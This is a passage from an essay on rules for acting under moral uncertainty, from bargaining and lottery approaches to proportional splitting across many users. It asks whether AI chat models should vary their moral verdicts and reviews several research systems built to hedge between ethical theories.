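Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the bargaining is only a metaphor and that no obvious fact determines what would happen without an agreement. They suggest several fallbacks, including each theory's worst result, doing nothing, and whatever is best for non-moral reasons. If an agent used the apparent default as her fallback, a rewording that made inaction look like the default could change her odds, even though the two options stayed the same.

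The rule's preference for lotteries comes from an aversion to moral risk, as one of their examples shows. An agent divides her credence equally between two theories, and the fallback is worth 0 on both. One act is certain to score 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. Another act is equally likely to produce those scores or the reverse. Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. But the Nash product is about 1.41 for the first act and 1.5 for the second, so she should prefer the second, which leaves it to chance which theory does better.

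This caution is peculiar because it protects only each theory's average. An act that might turn out wonderfully or terribly on every theory can have the same averages as an act that is safe on every theory, so the rule treats them as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this undesirable. They also object that the rule makes a weighted coin flip as good as dividing a resource, and that its verdicts can change when an agent considers several decisions together.

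For these reasons, they tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in 2019, although they thought the bargaining approach resisted fanaticism somewhat better. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question which approach is better. The philosophers who gave the most exact argument for randomizing between two verdicts have therefore not endorsed the rule behind it.

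### Lotteries when there are no scores

Nash bargaining requires each theory to score the options, though it does not compare scores across theories. In his 2012 article *Doing the best one can*, Nissan-Rozen defends lotteries for an agent who lacks such scores. He argues that she sometimes cannot assign exact moral values to her options without being arbitrary, and that a lottery is then sometimes the only rational choice.

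Nissan-Rozen's doctoral thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011), sets out the argument in detail. The agent has degrees of belief only in comparisons, such as "X is morally better than Y". He thinks she should never choose an act if another available act is more likely than not to be better. She can usually meet this demand by choosing the act that is probably best, but her comparisons can also form a cycle.

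In a simple case from Newberry and Ord, an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each of three theories. One ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and the last ranks Z above X above Y. Each of these claims then has a probability of 2/3: X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major defect of the moral parliament, since its verdict would depend on which pair of options it was considering. Nissan-Rozen sees them as a reason to use a lottery. Whichever option the agent picks for certain, another is probably better, but no option is more likely than not to be better than a lottery that gives each a 1/3 chance.

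To find the right odds in other cases, he imagines the agent playing a game against herself. Each player picks an option, and the payoff is the agent's degree of belief that this option is better than the other player's. Nash proved that such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. That strategy may be a lottery, and no option is more likely than not to be better than it.

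In one of his examples, three patients, P, Q and R, need the same donated kidney. On medical grounds, P is a better candidate than Q, and Q is better than R. But R needs a kidney only because he donated one of his own to P a few months earlier, which seems to give him a stronger claim than P. Suppose an evaluator has confidence 0.7 that P should get the kidney over Q, 0.65 that Q should get it over R, and 0.6 that R should get it over P.

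Nissan-Rozen's formula makes each patient's chance proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the evaluator's confidence in the comparison between the other two. This is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3 for P, 0.2 for Q and 0.4 for R. Dividing each by their sum gives P a 33% chance, Q 22% and R 44%. R gets the highest chance because only Q probably has a better claim than R, and the evaluator is fairly confident that P has a better claim than Q.

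Adding more patients does not necessarily spread the chances more widely. If seven more people were waiting, and the evaluator considered all of them worse than P, Q and R in every respect, those seven would get no chance. This kind of lottery never produces an answer that the evaluator considers clearly worse.

This argument differs from the view that drawing lots is fair. The philosopher John Broome holds that a lottery can partly satisfy the claim of every patient who needs the kidney, and that drawing lots can be right even when the evaluator has no moral doubts. Nissan-Rozen replies that if one patient has a slightly better chance of surviving the operation, drawing lots will lead to more deaths over many such decisions. He thinks moral uncertainty can justify a lottery between unequal candidates, but fairness alone cannot.

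But Nissan-Rozen's argument doesn't justify o3-mini's split on the footbridge case. A cycle needs at least three options, and that question allowed only two answers. In the two-theory example, A is better than B with a probability of 0.6, so his agent always chooses A. Adding options would not create a cycle if she still had only those two theories, because Theory 1 has more than half of her credence and its ranking would decide every comparison.

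Even when there is a cycle, a lottery can do harm if the agent has better information than she uses. Another example in the thesis involves three villages with 100, 200 and 400 inhabitants. Each act leads to the death of everyone in one village, but which village may depend on circumstances the agent doesn't know.

| | Probability 4/9 | Probability 3/9 | Probability 2/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 200 deaths | 200 deaths | 200 deaths |
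| Act 2 | 100 deaths | 400 deaths | 400 deaths |
| Act 3 | 200 deaths | 100 deaths | 400 deaths |

Act 1 probably kills fewer people than Act 2. Act 2 is more likely to do better than Act 3 than to do worse, and the same is true of Act 3 compared with Act 1. Nissan-Rozen's rule therefore gives each act a chance of 1/3. But Act 1 leads to 200 deaths on average, Act 2 to about 267 and Act 3 to about 211, so the lottery averages about 226. An agent willing to count deaths would choose Act 1, which averages about 26 fewer deaths than the lottery. Nissan-Rozen's case for lotteries is more persuasive when the agent has nothing similar to count, as when she compares medical need with a debt of gratitude.

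### Adding a compromise option

Suppose the agent in the two-theory example can choose a compromise, option C, as well as A and B. C scores 7 on Theory 1 and 21 on Theory 2, which is 70% of the best option's score on each theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 21 = 12.6, slightly more than B's 12.

Nash bargaining now also selects C. With the fallback at 0 on both theories, C's Nash product is 7^0.6 × 21^0.4, or about 10.9, compared with 7.92 for the best lottery between A and B. Mixing in any chance of A or B would lower this product. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt with the same proportions, the rule selects the compromise outright for any credence in the first theory between about 0.3 and 0.7.

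| Rule | A and B available | A, B and C available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | B | C |
| Sortition model | A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 | A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 |
| Moral parliament | A | C |
| Nash bargaining, fallback at 0 | A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 | C |
| Nissan-Rozen's rule | A | A |

The moral parliament chooses C because of the delegates' false belief about the lottery. If they all voted for their favourites, they would expect 6 points on Theory 1 and 12 on Theory 2. If they all voted for C, they would get 7 and 21, so both blocs gain by agreeing on C. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, Theory 1's 60 delegates would vote for A and get 10. Even if they believe in the lottery, Theory 1's delegates might insist on a deal in which some votes go to A. But any deal between A and C that leaves Theory 2's delegates better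 off gives C at least 57% of the votes, so the parliament still chooses C.

The sortition model does badly here because the agent never chooses C, which neither theory ranks first. Her lottery between A and B is worth 6 points on Theory 1 and 12 on Theory 2, less than C on both. An agent who alternated between A and B in this situation would be making a mistake according to both of her theories.

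Expected choiceworthiness selects C only narrowly. If C scored 6.5 and 19.5, its expected choiceworthiness would be 11.7 and the agent would choose B again, while Nash bargaining would still select C. Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness selects compromises too rarely. It trades points on one theory for points on another at a constant rate, so extreme options tend to win. When A is barely acceptable on one theory and B is barely acceptable on the other, they find it intuitive that an option reasonably good on both would be more appropriate than either.

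The agent may still randomize when a compromise is available. If her credence in Theory 1 rose to 0.8, then under Nash bargaining she would take A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. With her original credences, but with the original 60–40 lottery as the fallback instead of 0 on both theories, she would take A about 12% of the time and C the rest. And if C scored only 4 and 12 on the two theories, a fair coin flip between A and B would beat it on both, averaging 5 and 15, so she would return to the 60–40 lottery. The case for randomizing is therefore strongest when the available compromises are poor or missing.

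The wording of a question can determine whether a compromise is available. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two dying patients, has a credence of 0.5 in each of her two views about chimpanzee welfare. Under Nash bargaining, she should flip a fair coin if someone asks her which patient should get the whole vial, but she should divide the drug every time if she is free to do so.

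## Theory: one model answering many people

The rules so far apply to an agent who faces a choice once. A popular chatbot faces the same choice many times because many people ask it the same question, and this provides the strongest argument for letting its verdicts vary. Suppose 1,000 people in separate but similar situations ask a model to choose between options A and B from the two-theory example, and the model has a credence of 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2. If it answers A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, about 600 people will hear A and about 400 will hear B. Each theory then determines a share of the advice equal to the model's credence in it, much as a donor torn between two causes might give 60% of her money to one and 40% to the other.

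### Dividing a budget between theories

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the donor's policy. In a case they call Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune. According to one moral theory, she should fund deworming pills for children in distant countries, and according to another, she should support local soup kitchens. The three philosophers think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. Their general principle, Proportionality, is that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources according to that theory. They add that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow it.

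Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she gives d% of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness of her donations is 260 + 0.8d. This is 340 if she gives everything to deworming and 308 if she splits her money 60–40.

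The rule can favour a split if returns diminish, for instance because a charity runs out of good uses for money, but the best split would match her credences only by coincidence. A model that sent every donor to the same charity might give it more money than it could use well, which is a reason for the model to vary its answers about where to donate. This reason doesn't apply to the footbridge dilemma, because the thousandth death is as bad as the first.

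The intuition in favour of splitting may also be a bias. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Lloyd, describes investors who are offered four bond funds and one stock fund and often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds. Similar investors who are offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put only one-fifth into bonds. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral cases survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting under factual uncertainty. Readers who don't share his intuition will need a further argument.

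### What changes when the question repeats

Lloyd offers the beginnings of a theory. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect her luck to even out, so she will very likely end up ahead if she always chooses the bet with the highest average payoff. Moral mistakes don't even out, because a moral theory that is right about one case is right about every case of exactly the same type. So if a model gives 1,000 people the same answer to the same type of moral question, either all of them get good advice or none of them do.

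| Answers to 1,000 people | Total on Theory 1 | Total on Theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 10,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| All B | 0 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| 600 A and 400 B | 6,000 | 12,000 | 8,400 |

An agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would still answer B every time, since multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change their order. But a cautious agent might now prefer to vary her answers, as insurance against giving everyone the wrong advice. On Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, a single coin flip scored less than either option. Over 1,000 answers, however, the 60–40 split secures about 6,000 points whichever theory is true, with a 0.4 chance of about 6,000 more. Its score is about 6,000 + 0.4² × 6,000 = 6,960, compared with 3,600 for always answering A and 4,800 for always answering B.

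This is a better argument for verdict variability than any that applies to a single choice, but it doesn't support odds of 60–40. The same cautious agent would do better by answering A to 750 people and B to 250, which scores 7,500 points on both theories. She also has to put the theories' scores on a common scale, which Proportionality doesn't require. She doesn't need to randomize, because she could give each answer to a fixed share of the people who ask. Random draws are only a convenient way to approximate that division when a model answers each request separately.

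Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a related defence of randomizing. Their example is James, who has a fixed budget and is unsure how to weigh reducing poverty against improving animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. Nash bargaining can justify splitting even if every dollar does as much good as the last, but it ranks using a weighted coin flip to choose one cause for the whole budget as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy to flip the coin.

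In a footnote, they consider the reply that if it is desirable for a population of donors to split its money, it makes no difference whether each donor splits or flips a weighted coin, because the flips will almost certainly average out to a split. They object that this uses an answer to the problem of moral uncertainty to help solve a coordination problem. They would rather work out how to act under moral uncertainty in the abstract before asking which procedures have good consequences in practice.

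That is a fair objection if James controls only his own budget. It is less persuasive against a developer who decides how one model will answer everyone, because that decision also sets the pattern of answers across the population. The developer would still need a reason to want a split, such as Proportionality or caution about moral risk.

### Where splitting fails

Proportionality provides no guidance when an agent can't divide what she is choosing. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Trolley, she can save two strangers by pushing a man named George in front of a trolley. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Even if she could instead dangle his legs over the track, so that he survived and only one stranger died, doing so would still violate his rights.

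A model that answered 1,000 people in this situation could tell about 100 of them to push and 900 not to. If they all followed its advice, about 100 of them would each kill a man. The second theory, in which the model has 90% credence, condemns these killings. Anyone who thinks the agent should leave George alone in a single case will probably find this worse.

In other cases, splitting is possible but disastrous. In Mining Safari, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. The agent can use its bricks to block one shaft, which floods the other, or divide them between the shafts, which kills all the animals. It gives equal credence to the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it counts for less. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that on Kagan's view it counts a quarter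 as much.

| Action | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Varied advice could cause the same disaster. Two rescuers might each control half the bricks and separately ask a model which shaft to block. If the model picks a shaft at random each time, they will get different answers half the time, and then every animal will die. The average result is worth 7.5 on Singer's view and 3.75 on Kagan's, which is less than half the value of blocking neither shaft.

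The two halves of a split can also cancel each other out. In Procreation, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. On each theory, spending everything on the programme it favours scores 10, spending everything on the opposing programme scores −10, and spending everything on nets scores 3. If she divides her savings equally between fertility and contraception, she scores 0 on both theories, the same as if she had done nothing. Spending everything on nets scores 3 on both. A model that sent half of all donors to each programme would waste their money in the same way.

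The analogy with a donor's budget therefore works best when people's actions don't affect one another, as in Torn Up, where soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming. This condition may hold for many requests for personal advice, but it often fails for requests about donations, voting or shared resources.

### Bargaining over shares

Kaczmarek and colleagues handle these cases by imagining a market between moral theories. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, or make a contract if they all benefit. The Nash bargaining solution selects the contract, taking the proportional split as the outcome if they don't agree. In Torn Up, the representatives gain nothing from a deal, so Jane splits her fortune. In Procreation, they agree to spend everything on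 malaria nets.

When the agent can't divide the resource, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket that gives her a chance of deciding. In Mining Safari, a coin toss between the two shafts would be worth an average of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth more on both views (16 and 8), so the representatives agree to do that instead of holding the draw.

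In Trolley, the representatives have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the agent could either hold the lottery, and so push George with a probability of 10%, or do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which means never pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds randomizing plausible here, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They leave the question open but note that only the second method gives the agent a concrete plan. Under that method, she would always choose A in the two-theory example, so even a theory designed to defend proportional giving may not support proportional answers.

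Lloyd's property rights theory also gives each moral theory a share of the resources and allows trade, but it chooses between possible deals differently. It considers only deals that every representative finds at least as good as the fallback and that can't be improved for one representative without making another worse off. For each representative, it calculates the fraction of these deals that the representative likes no better than the deal in question. A deal's lowest fraction shows how it ranks with the representative who likes it least, and Lloyd's theory selects the deal for which this fraction is highest. This requires only rankings, so it can include moral theories that don't provide suitable scores.

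Lloyd's property rights theory also protects cautious moral theories. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that favours health charities, and its representative values money with diminishing returns. Under Nash bargaining with a lottery as the fallback, the representative would settle for about half the budget rather than risk getting nothing. Lloyd's theory gives her 60% of it.

For indivisible goods, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each unit, so that with enough units, each theory's share approaches the agent's credence in it. With 1,000 units and a credence of 0.6, a theory's share would fall between about 57% and 63% in 95% of such series of draws. If a model's answers are units of a resource, this is a precise argument for answering each request at odds of 60–40. But unlike a donor dividing her own money, a model is answering questions about other people's choices. The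 theories' representatives might also prefer to trade their lottery tickets.

### Trading influence across questions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which trade makes a large difference. Jenny faces two independent decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

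| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions separately, using Nash bargaining with each theory's worst result as the fallback, she will flip a fair coin for each decision. All four plans are then equally likely, so her expected score is 0 on both theories. One time in four, she will kill someone and support homeless people, which both theories rank close to the bottom. If she makes the decisions together, she will let the two people die and spend the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Picking one theory at random and following it on both decisions would also average 0.

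The decision about killing makes a difference of 19 points on the common-sense theory but only 1 point on total utilitarianism, and the reverse is true of the decision about the money. Jenny does better when she follows each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory. She can work this out without an exchange rate between the theories, because she compares the stakes of the two decisions within each theory.

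A model that answered both questions for many people could do the same. If it always advised against the killing and always recommended reducing extinction risk, its advice would score 9 under both theories. If it flipped a coin for each answer, it would average 0 under both. The first model would always give the same answer to each question, but its verdicts would look inconsistent to someone who expected it to follow a single theory.

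Lloyd shows that theories can trade across time as well. In the case Priorities, an agent gives two theories equal credence. She receives 100 units of a resource to spend on goods D or E, and later another 100 to spend on E or F. One theory values each unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, while the other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If each theory controls half of each batch, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the agent instead spends the whole first batch on D and the whole second on F, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

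Lloyd argues that if she spends the first batch badly, she should still spend the second on F. She doesn't need a record of her past decisions, because she can work out afresh what the theories would have agreed to. A model with no memory of other conversations could therefore follow such a bargain if it could judge which other questions people ask and how much each theory has at stake in them, though that would be difficult. Lloyd suggests that a simpler procedure could approximate his theory, but leaves finding one to future research.

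It is also unclear which decisions an agent should settle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any limit short of a plan for her whole life would be arbitrary, and they count this against Nash bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are the plans she can decide on at the time, and that Jenny can decide both matters at once. For a model, the answer depends on who counts as the decision-maker. Someone who asks about the killing may never mention the donation, so the model has nothing to trade within that conversation, but the people who train it can consider both questions together.

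Some questions may matter equally under both theories. Trade then gains little, but the questions could still be divided between the theories. If Theory 1 and Theory 2 gave different answers to ten equally important questions, a model could follow Theory 1 on six and Theory 2 on four. That is the split expected from a 60–40 lottery on every question, but everyone who asked the same question would get the same answer. Proportional influence therefore requires varied answers to the same question only when there are too few questions to divide.

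### Lotteries and fairness

Broome holds that when people compete for a scarce good such as a kidney, drawing lots may partly satisfy every claim. People who ask a model for advice don't compete in this way, because it can give them all the same best answer. Choosing its answers by lottery therefore doesn't satisfy any claim that would otherwise go unmet.

The insurance argument is also harder to accept for someone asking for advice. Varying the answers makes it less likely that everyone gets bad advice, but ensures that some people do. If the model varies its answers in proportion to its credences, each person has a 0.52 chance of getting the better verdict, compared with 0.6 if it always answers A. A developer may care about the total effect of all the answers, but each person asked about her own case and may reasonably want the best answer for it.

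People affected by the advice may have competing claims even if the people asking for it don't. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get a kidney, drawing lots may be fair. The model can then recommend a lottery every time, and the hospital can hold it openly. If the model made the draw internally instead, the patient who lost couldn't check the odds.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe the market as giving each theory's representative a fair share of the agent's resources. This is only an analogy, because the representatives are imaginary and nobody is wronged when one of them loses. But real people hold these theories, and they might object if a widely used model always took one side of a serious moral dispute. Their complaint would be about the model's influence on public opinion. A lottery designed to address it would need odds based on how many people hold each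 view, which could differ greatly from the model's credences.

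## Systems built to apply a rule for moral uncertainty

A designer who builds a rule for moral uncertainty into a machine has to specify the credence in each moral theory, the score each theory gives each option, and the rule that combines them. These systems are much simpler than a chatbot, but they show how a system behaves when it is designed to hedge. An outsider can ask where the credences come from, whether the same input always gives the same verdict, and whether a user can see the reasons for the verdict.

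Kyle Bogosian proposed a machine that applies a rule for moral uncertainty in 2017. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) summarizes his argument that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and that a machine that follows a single theory is probably following the wrong one. His framework maximizes expected choiceworthiness, using the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation so that every theory's scores have the same spread. He suggested setting the credence in each theory to the share of philosophers who endorse it. He did not test the framework in experiments.

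### Voting in simulated trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents by trial and error in small grid worlds. A trolley moves towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track or trigger a "doomsday" event that harms a great many people.

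The designer sets the agent's credences in utilitarianism and deontology, based on either her own beliefs or a survey, and the agent never revises them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agents on many different credences, so a designer can change the credences without retraining the agent.

Ecoffet and Lehman were wary of expected choiceworthiness because multiplying deontology's scores by ten changed what the agent did, so they tested two voting rules instead. In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory, and every network has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The program weights each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The rule is named after Nash equilibria and is different from the Nash bargaining solution.

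When the agent faced a single trolley problem with one switch, each network spent its whole voting budget on its highest-ranked action, so the more credible theory won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems on a single budget, the networks kept some votes in case the next decision had higher stakes, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

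Nash voting also missed compromises. In one version the agent had three options, with these scores:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artifacts the agent only pushed the man or did nothing. After Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against opponents whose theory varied unpredictably, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

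Variance voting prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores. It divides the scores by their typical spread across all the situations the agent might face, so a trolley heading for ten people still counts for more than a trolley heading for two. Under this rule, the agent chose the compromise when its credences in the theories were similar.

But adding the doomsday option, which both theories rank last, often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so it widens utilitarianism's spread far more, and dividing by that spread shrinks utilitarianism's preference for diverting. In a simplified version with a single choice and X anywhere from 1 to 10, the credence in utilitarianism the agent needs before it will save ten people rises from about 0.37 to about 0.78. Rewording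 a question to mention a terrible option that nobody would choose could therefore reverse a system's verdict even if the system follows its rule correctly.

The agent took random actions only in training, to help it explore. To test each rule, Ecoffet and Lehman ran the agent once for every combination of 300 credence splits and 300 values of X with the randomness switched off, so the same credences and X gave the same action. Retraining might still have changed some results, since each chart comes from a single training run and Nash voting was often unstable. Anyone with access to the program can read each theory's votes and see why an action won, though the agent can't explain its choices in words.

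### The case against a lottery at every step

Ecoffet and Lehman raised a general objection to voting rules that involve chance, including Random Dictator, which works in the same way as the sortition model. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that condemns all technology, and one of the agent's available actions would shut down the internet forever. This would be a catastrophe under every other theory. A lottery that gives each theory a chance in proportion to its credence will sometimes select the shutdown. At a probability of 0.001 per draw, the agent has a 63% chance of shutting down the internet at least once in 1,000 draws, and a 99% chance in 5,000.

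Nash bargaining has the same problem if the fallback is each theory's worst result. If all actions other than the shutdown have the same value under the anti-technology theory, that theory's gain is zero unless the shutdown has some chance of being chosen. The best lottery again gives the shutdown a probability of 0.001.

The agent could draw once before deployment and keep the result. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy agents with different credences, and every change in credences would require another draw. The objection would apply even more to a chatbot that drew again in each conversation. It is strongest where one possible answer is catastrophic, and has little force against varying advice about whether to fund deworming or soup kitchens.

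### Combining language models of three theories

Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's framework to written descriptions of actions. They trained copies of DeBERTa-v3, a language model that scores text instead of writing it, on examples for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (judging actions by the character they express). They weighted the three theories equally because a survey had found philosophers almost evenly divided: 32% favoured consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. The system adds the normalized scores and selects the action with the highest total. No step is random, so the same set of options should always get the same verdict.

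The main test used short scenarios from ETHICS, a public dataset of moral judgments. The combined system agreed with the dataset's commonsense labels 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the virtue ethics model, 76.5% for the utilitarian one and 71.5% for the deontological one. Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined system with Delphi, an earlier system trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. They agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13, which is too small a difference to favour either. Neither test covered moral dilemmas, so the results show that combining three imperfect models helps with fairly easy cases, but provide little evidence of how well the system hedges.

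The scores are also questionable. The deontological score is the model's probability that an action is permissible, which Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge is not a measure of choiceworthiness. A model might give a small lie a worse score than a particular killing because it is more certain that the lie is wrong.

Another problem is that the normalization makes the stakes irrelevant when there are only two options. Bogosian wanted to divide by the spread over a representative set of actions, but such a set is hard to choose, so Takeshita and colleagues divided by the spread over only the options being compared. With two options, this makes the gap between them the same size under every theory. Since the three theories have equal weight, the system picks the option that most of them favour, as My Favourite Option would.

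A user can see how each theory scored the options, which Takeshita and colleagues had hoped would serve as an explanation. But all three students said that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two said the same about non-experts, because neither system gives reasons.

### Limiting the influence of improbable theories

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) gives mathematical results for designers of systems that apply a rule for moral uncertainty. Its example is a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50% chance they are home. One person has visibly collapsed in the right room. The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which scores going to the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 0.01 credence in a deontological theory with an obligation to save anyone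 in immediate danger, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Expected choiceworthiness is about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes to the right room even though utilitarianism favors the left.

Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness can lead to such fanaticism no matter how small the theory's credence is. They offer two alternatives. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores, up to a set share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. The highest median ranks options by their credence-weighted median score. Under either rule, the robot would go to the left room.

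Both rules have drawbacks. A trimmed mean that discards up to 10% at each end gives the deontological theory no weight at a credence of 0.10 but full weight at 0.11, which makes the robot change rooms. The highest median is never fanatical in this sense, but once one theory has more than half the credence, the rule gives the others no weight, whatever the stakes. Neither rule uses chance, and Szabo and colleagues mention a random choice only for an exact tie.

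In their main example, a credence is the share of people in a society who support a theory. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) similarly represents a society's moral views as a small number of classes with distinct preferences. Such shares are easier to justify than numbers a designer picks, because surveys can measure them. But a theory's popularity is not the probability that it is true, so a rule that uses these shares is closer to an election than to one person's choice under moral uncertainty.

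In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) let these credences change with the circumstances. In their version, the robot can save either one patient or a supply of insulin that may save many diabetics if a military blockade continues. The robot has too little time to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less weight when scoring the insulin room and leave its weight unchanged for the patient's room. The verdict can then differ between two similar emergencies, and the designer can explain why.

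Szabo and Modgil prove that, under a broad class of rules, using different credences for different options can make an option lose even though every theory prefers it. Suppose A scores 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while B scores 9 and 1. If the first theory has a credence of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, A gets 2.8 and B gets 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the robot's doubt about the blockade is factual, so a utilitarian could more simply account for the chance that the blockade ends when scoring the insulin room, without changing the credences.

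### Asking a language model to choose the rule

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to guide chatbots' written reasoning with moral theory. In their method, a model first reads a list of 37 "grounds", such as utilitarianism, care ethics and stakeholder analysis, and selects those that suit the situation. It then receives the selected grounds in its instructions, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.

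Five of the grounds are strategies for moral uncertainty. "Probabilistic Moral Uncertainty" is to assign credibility to competing theories and choose the most probable answer, much like My Favourite Option. "Optimization" is to maximize expected value. The others are to commit to the most defensible framework, to compare several frameworks, and to choose the option with the least harmful outcome. None includes an instruction to randomize. The model may select several strategies at once, including ones that conflict. In the two-theory example, A is the most probable answer, but B has the highest expected value.

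Lee and colleagues tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, on dilemmas in six languages. Each question describes a character's values and asks whether that character would find an action acceptable. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". In one dilemma, a fire chief has taken wood from felled trees for himself, and the model must decide whether a character who values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness of honest mistakes would find it acceptable to punish him. The correct answer is "ambiguous". These questions test whether a model can apply someone else's values, which is a different skill from acting well under its own moral uncertainty.

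The two-step method raised Qwen3-4B's average test score by 0.81 points out of 100 but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.46 and Gemma3-4B's by 3.46. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had reached the correct answer. With this training, scores on the six-language dilemmas rose by an average of 3.71 points over the original models. Most of the gain seems to come from the training, since the trained Qwen3-4B scored 61.37 without any grounds and 62.80 with them. For English questions, the probabilistic strategy was associated with a 9.6-point gain, the largest of any ground, but the moral uncertainty strategies as a group lowered scores in Korean and Chinese.

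Repeated runs of one model on the same question don't always produce the same grounds. Their agreement was 0.468 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the final answer changed as a result, but a model could correctly apply one strategy in one run and a conflicting strategy in the next.

Any credences come from the model's own reasoning, not from a designer or survey. A user can read the selected grounds and the reasoning, usually in her own language, which is more of an explanation than the earlier systems offer. But the explanation is only partly reliable. Before training, Qwen3-4B's reasoning used 52% of the grounds it had selected in a small sample of English answers, and after training it used 61%. In the fire chief's case, the untrained model selected ten grounds, explicitly mentioned two and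 answered "yes". A strategy's presence among the selected grounds is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it.

### What an ordinary chat model lacks

With Ecoffet and Lehman's agent, a researcher can hold the credence in utilitarianism at 0.6, add people to the track and find the point at which the verdict changes. She can't do this with o3-mini, which split 71–29 on the footbridge case, because an ordinary chat model has no stored credences to hold constant, no separate scores for each theory and no fixed rule for combining the two. If the split changed after she added people, she couldn't tell whether the stakes or the new wording had changed it.

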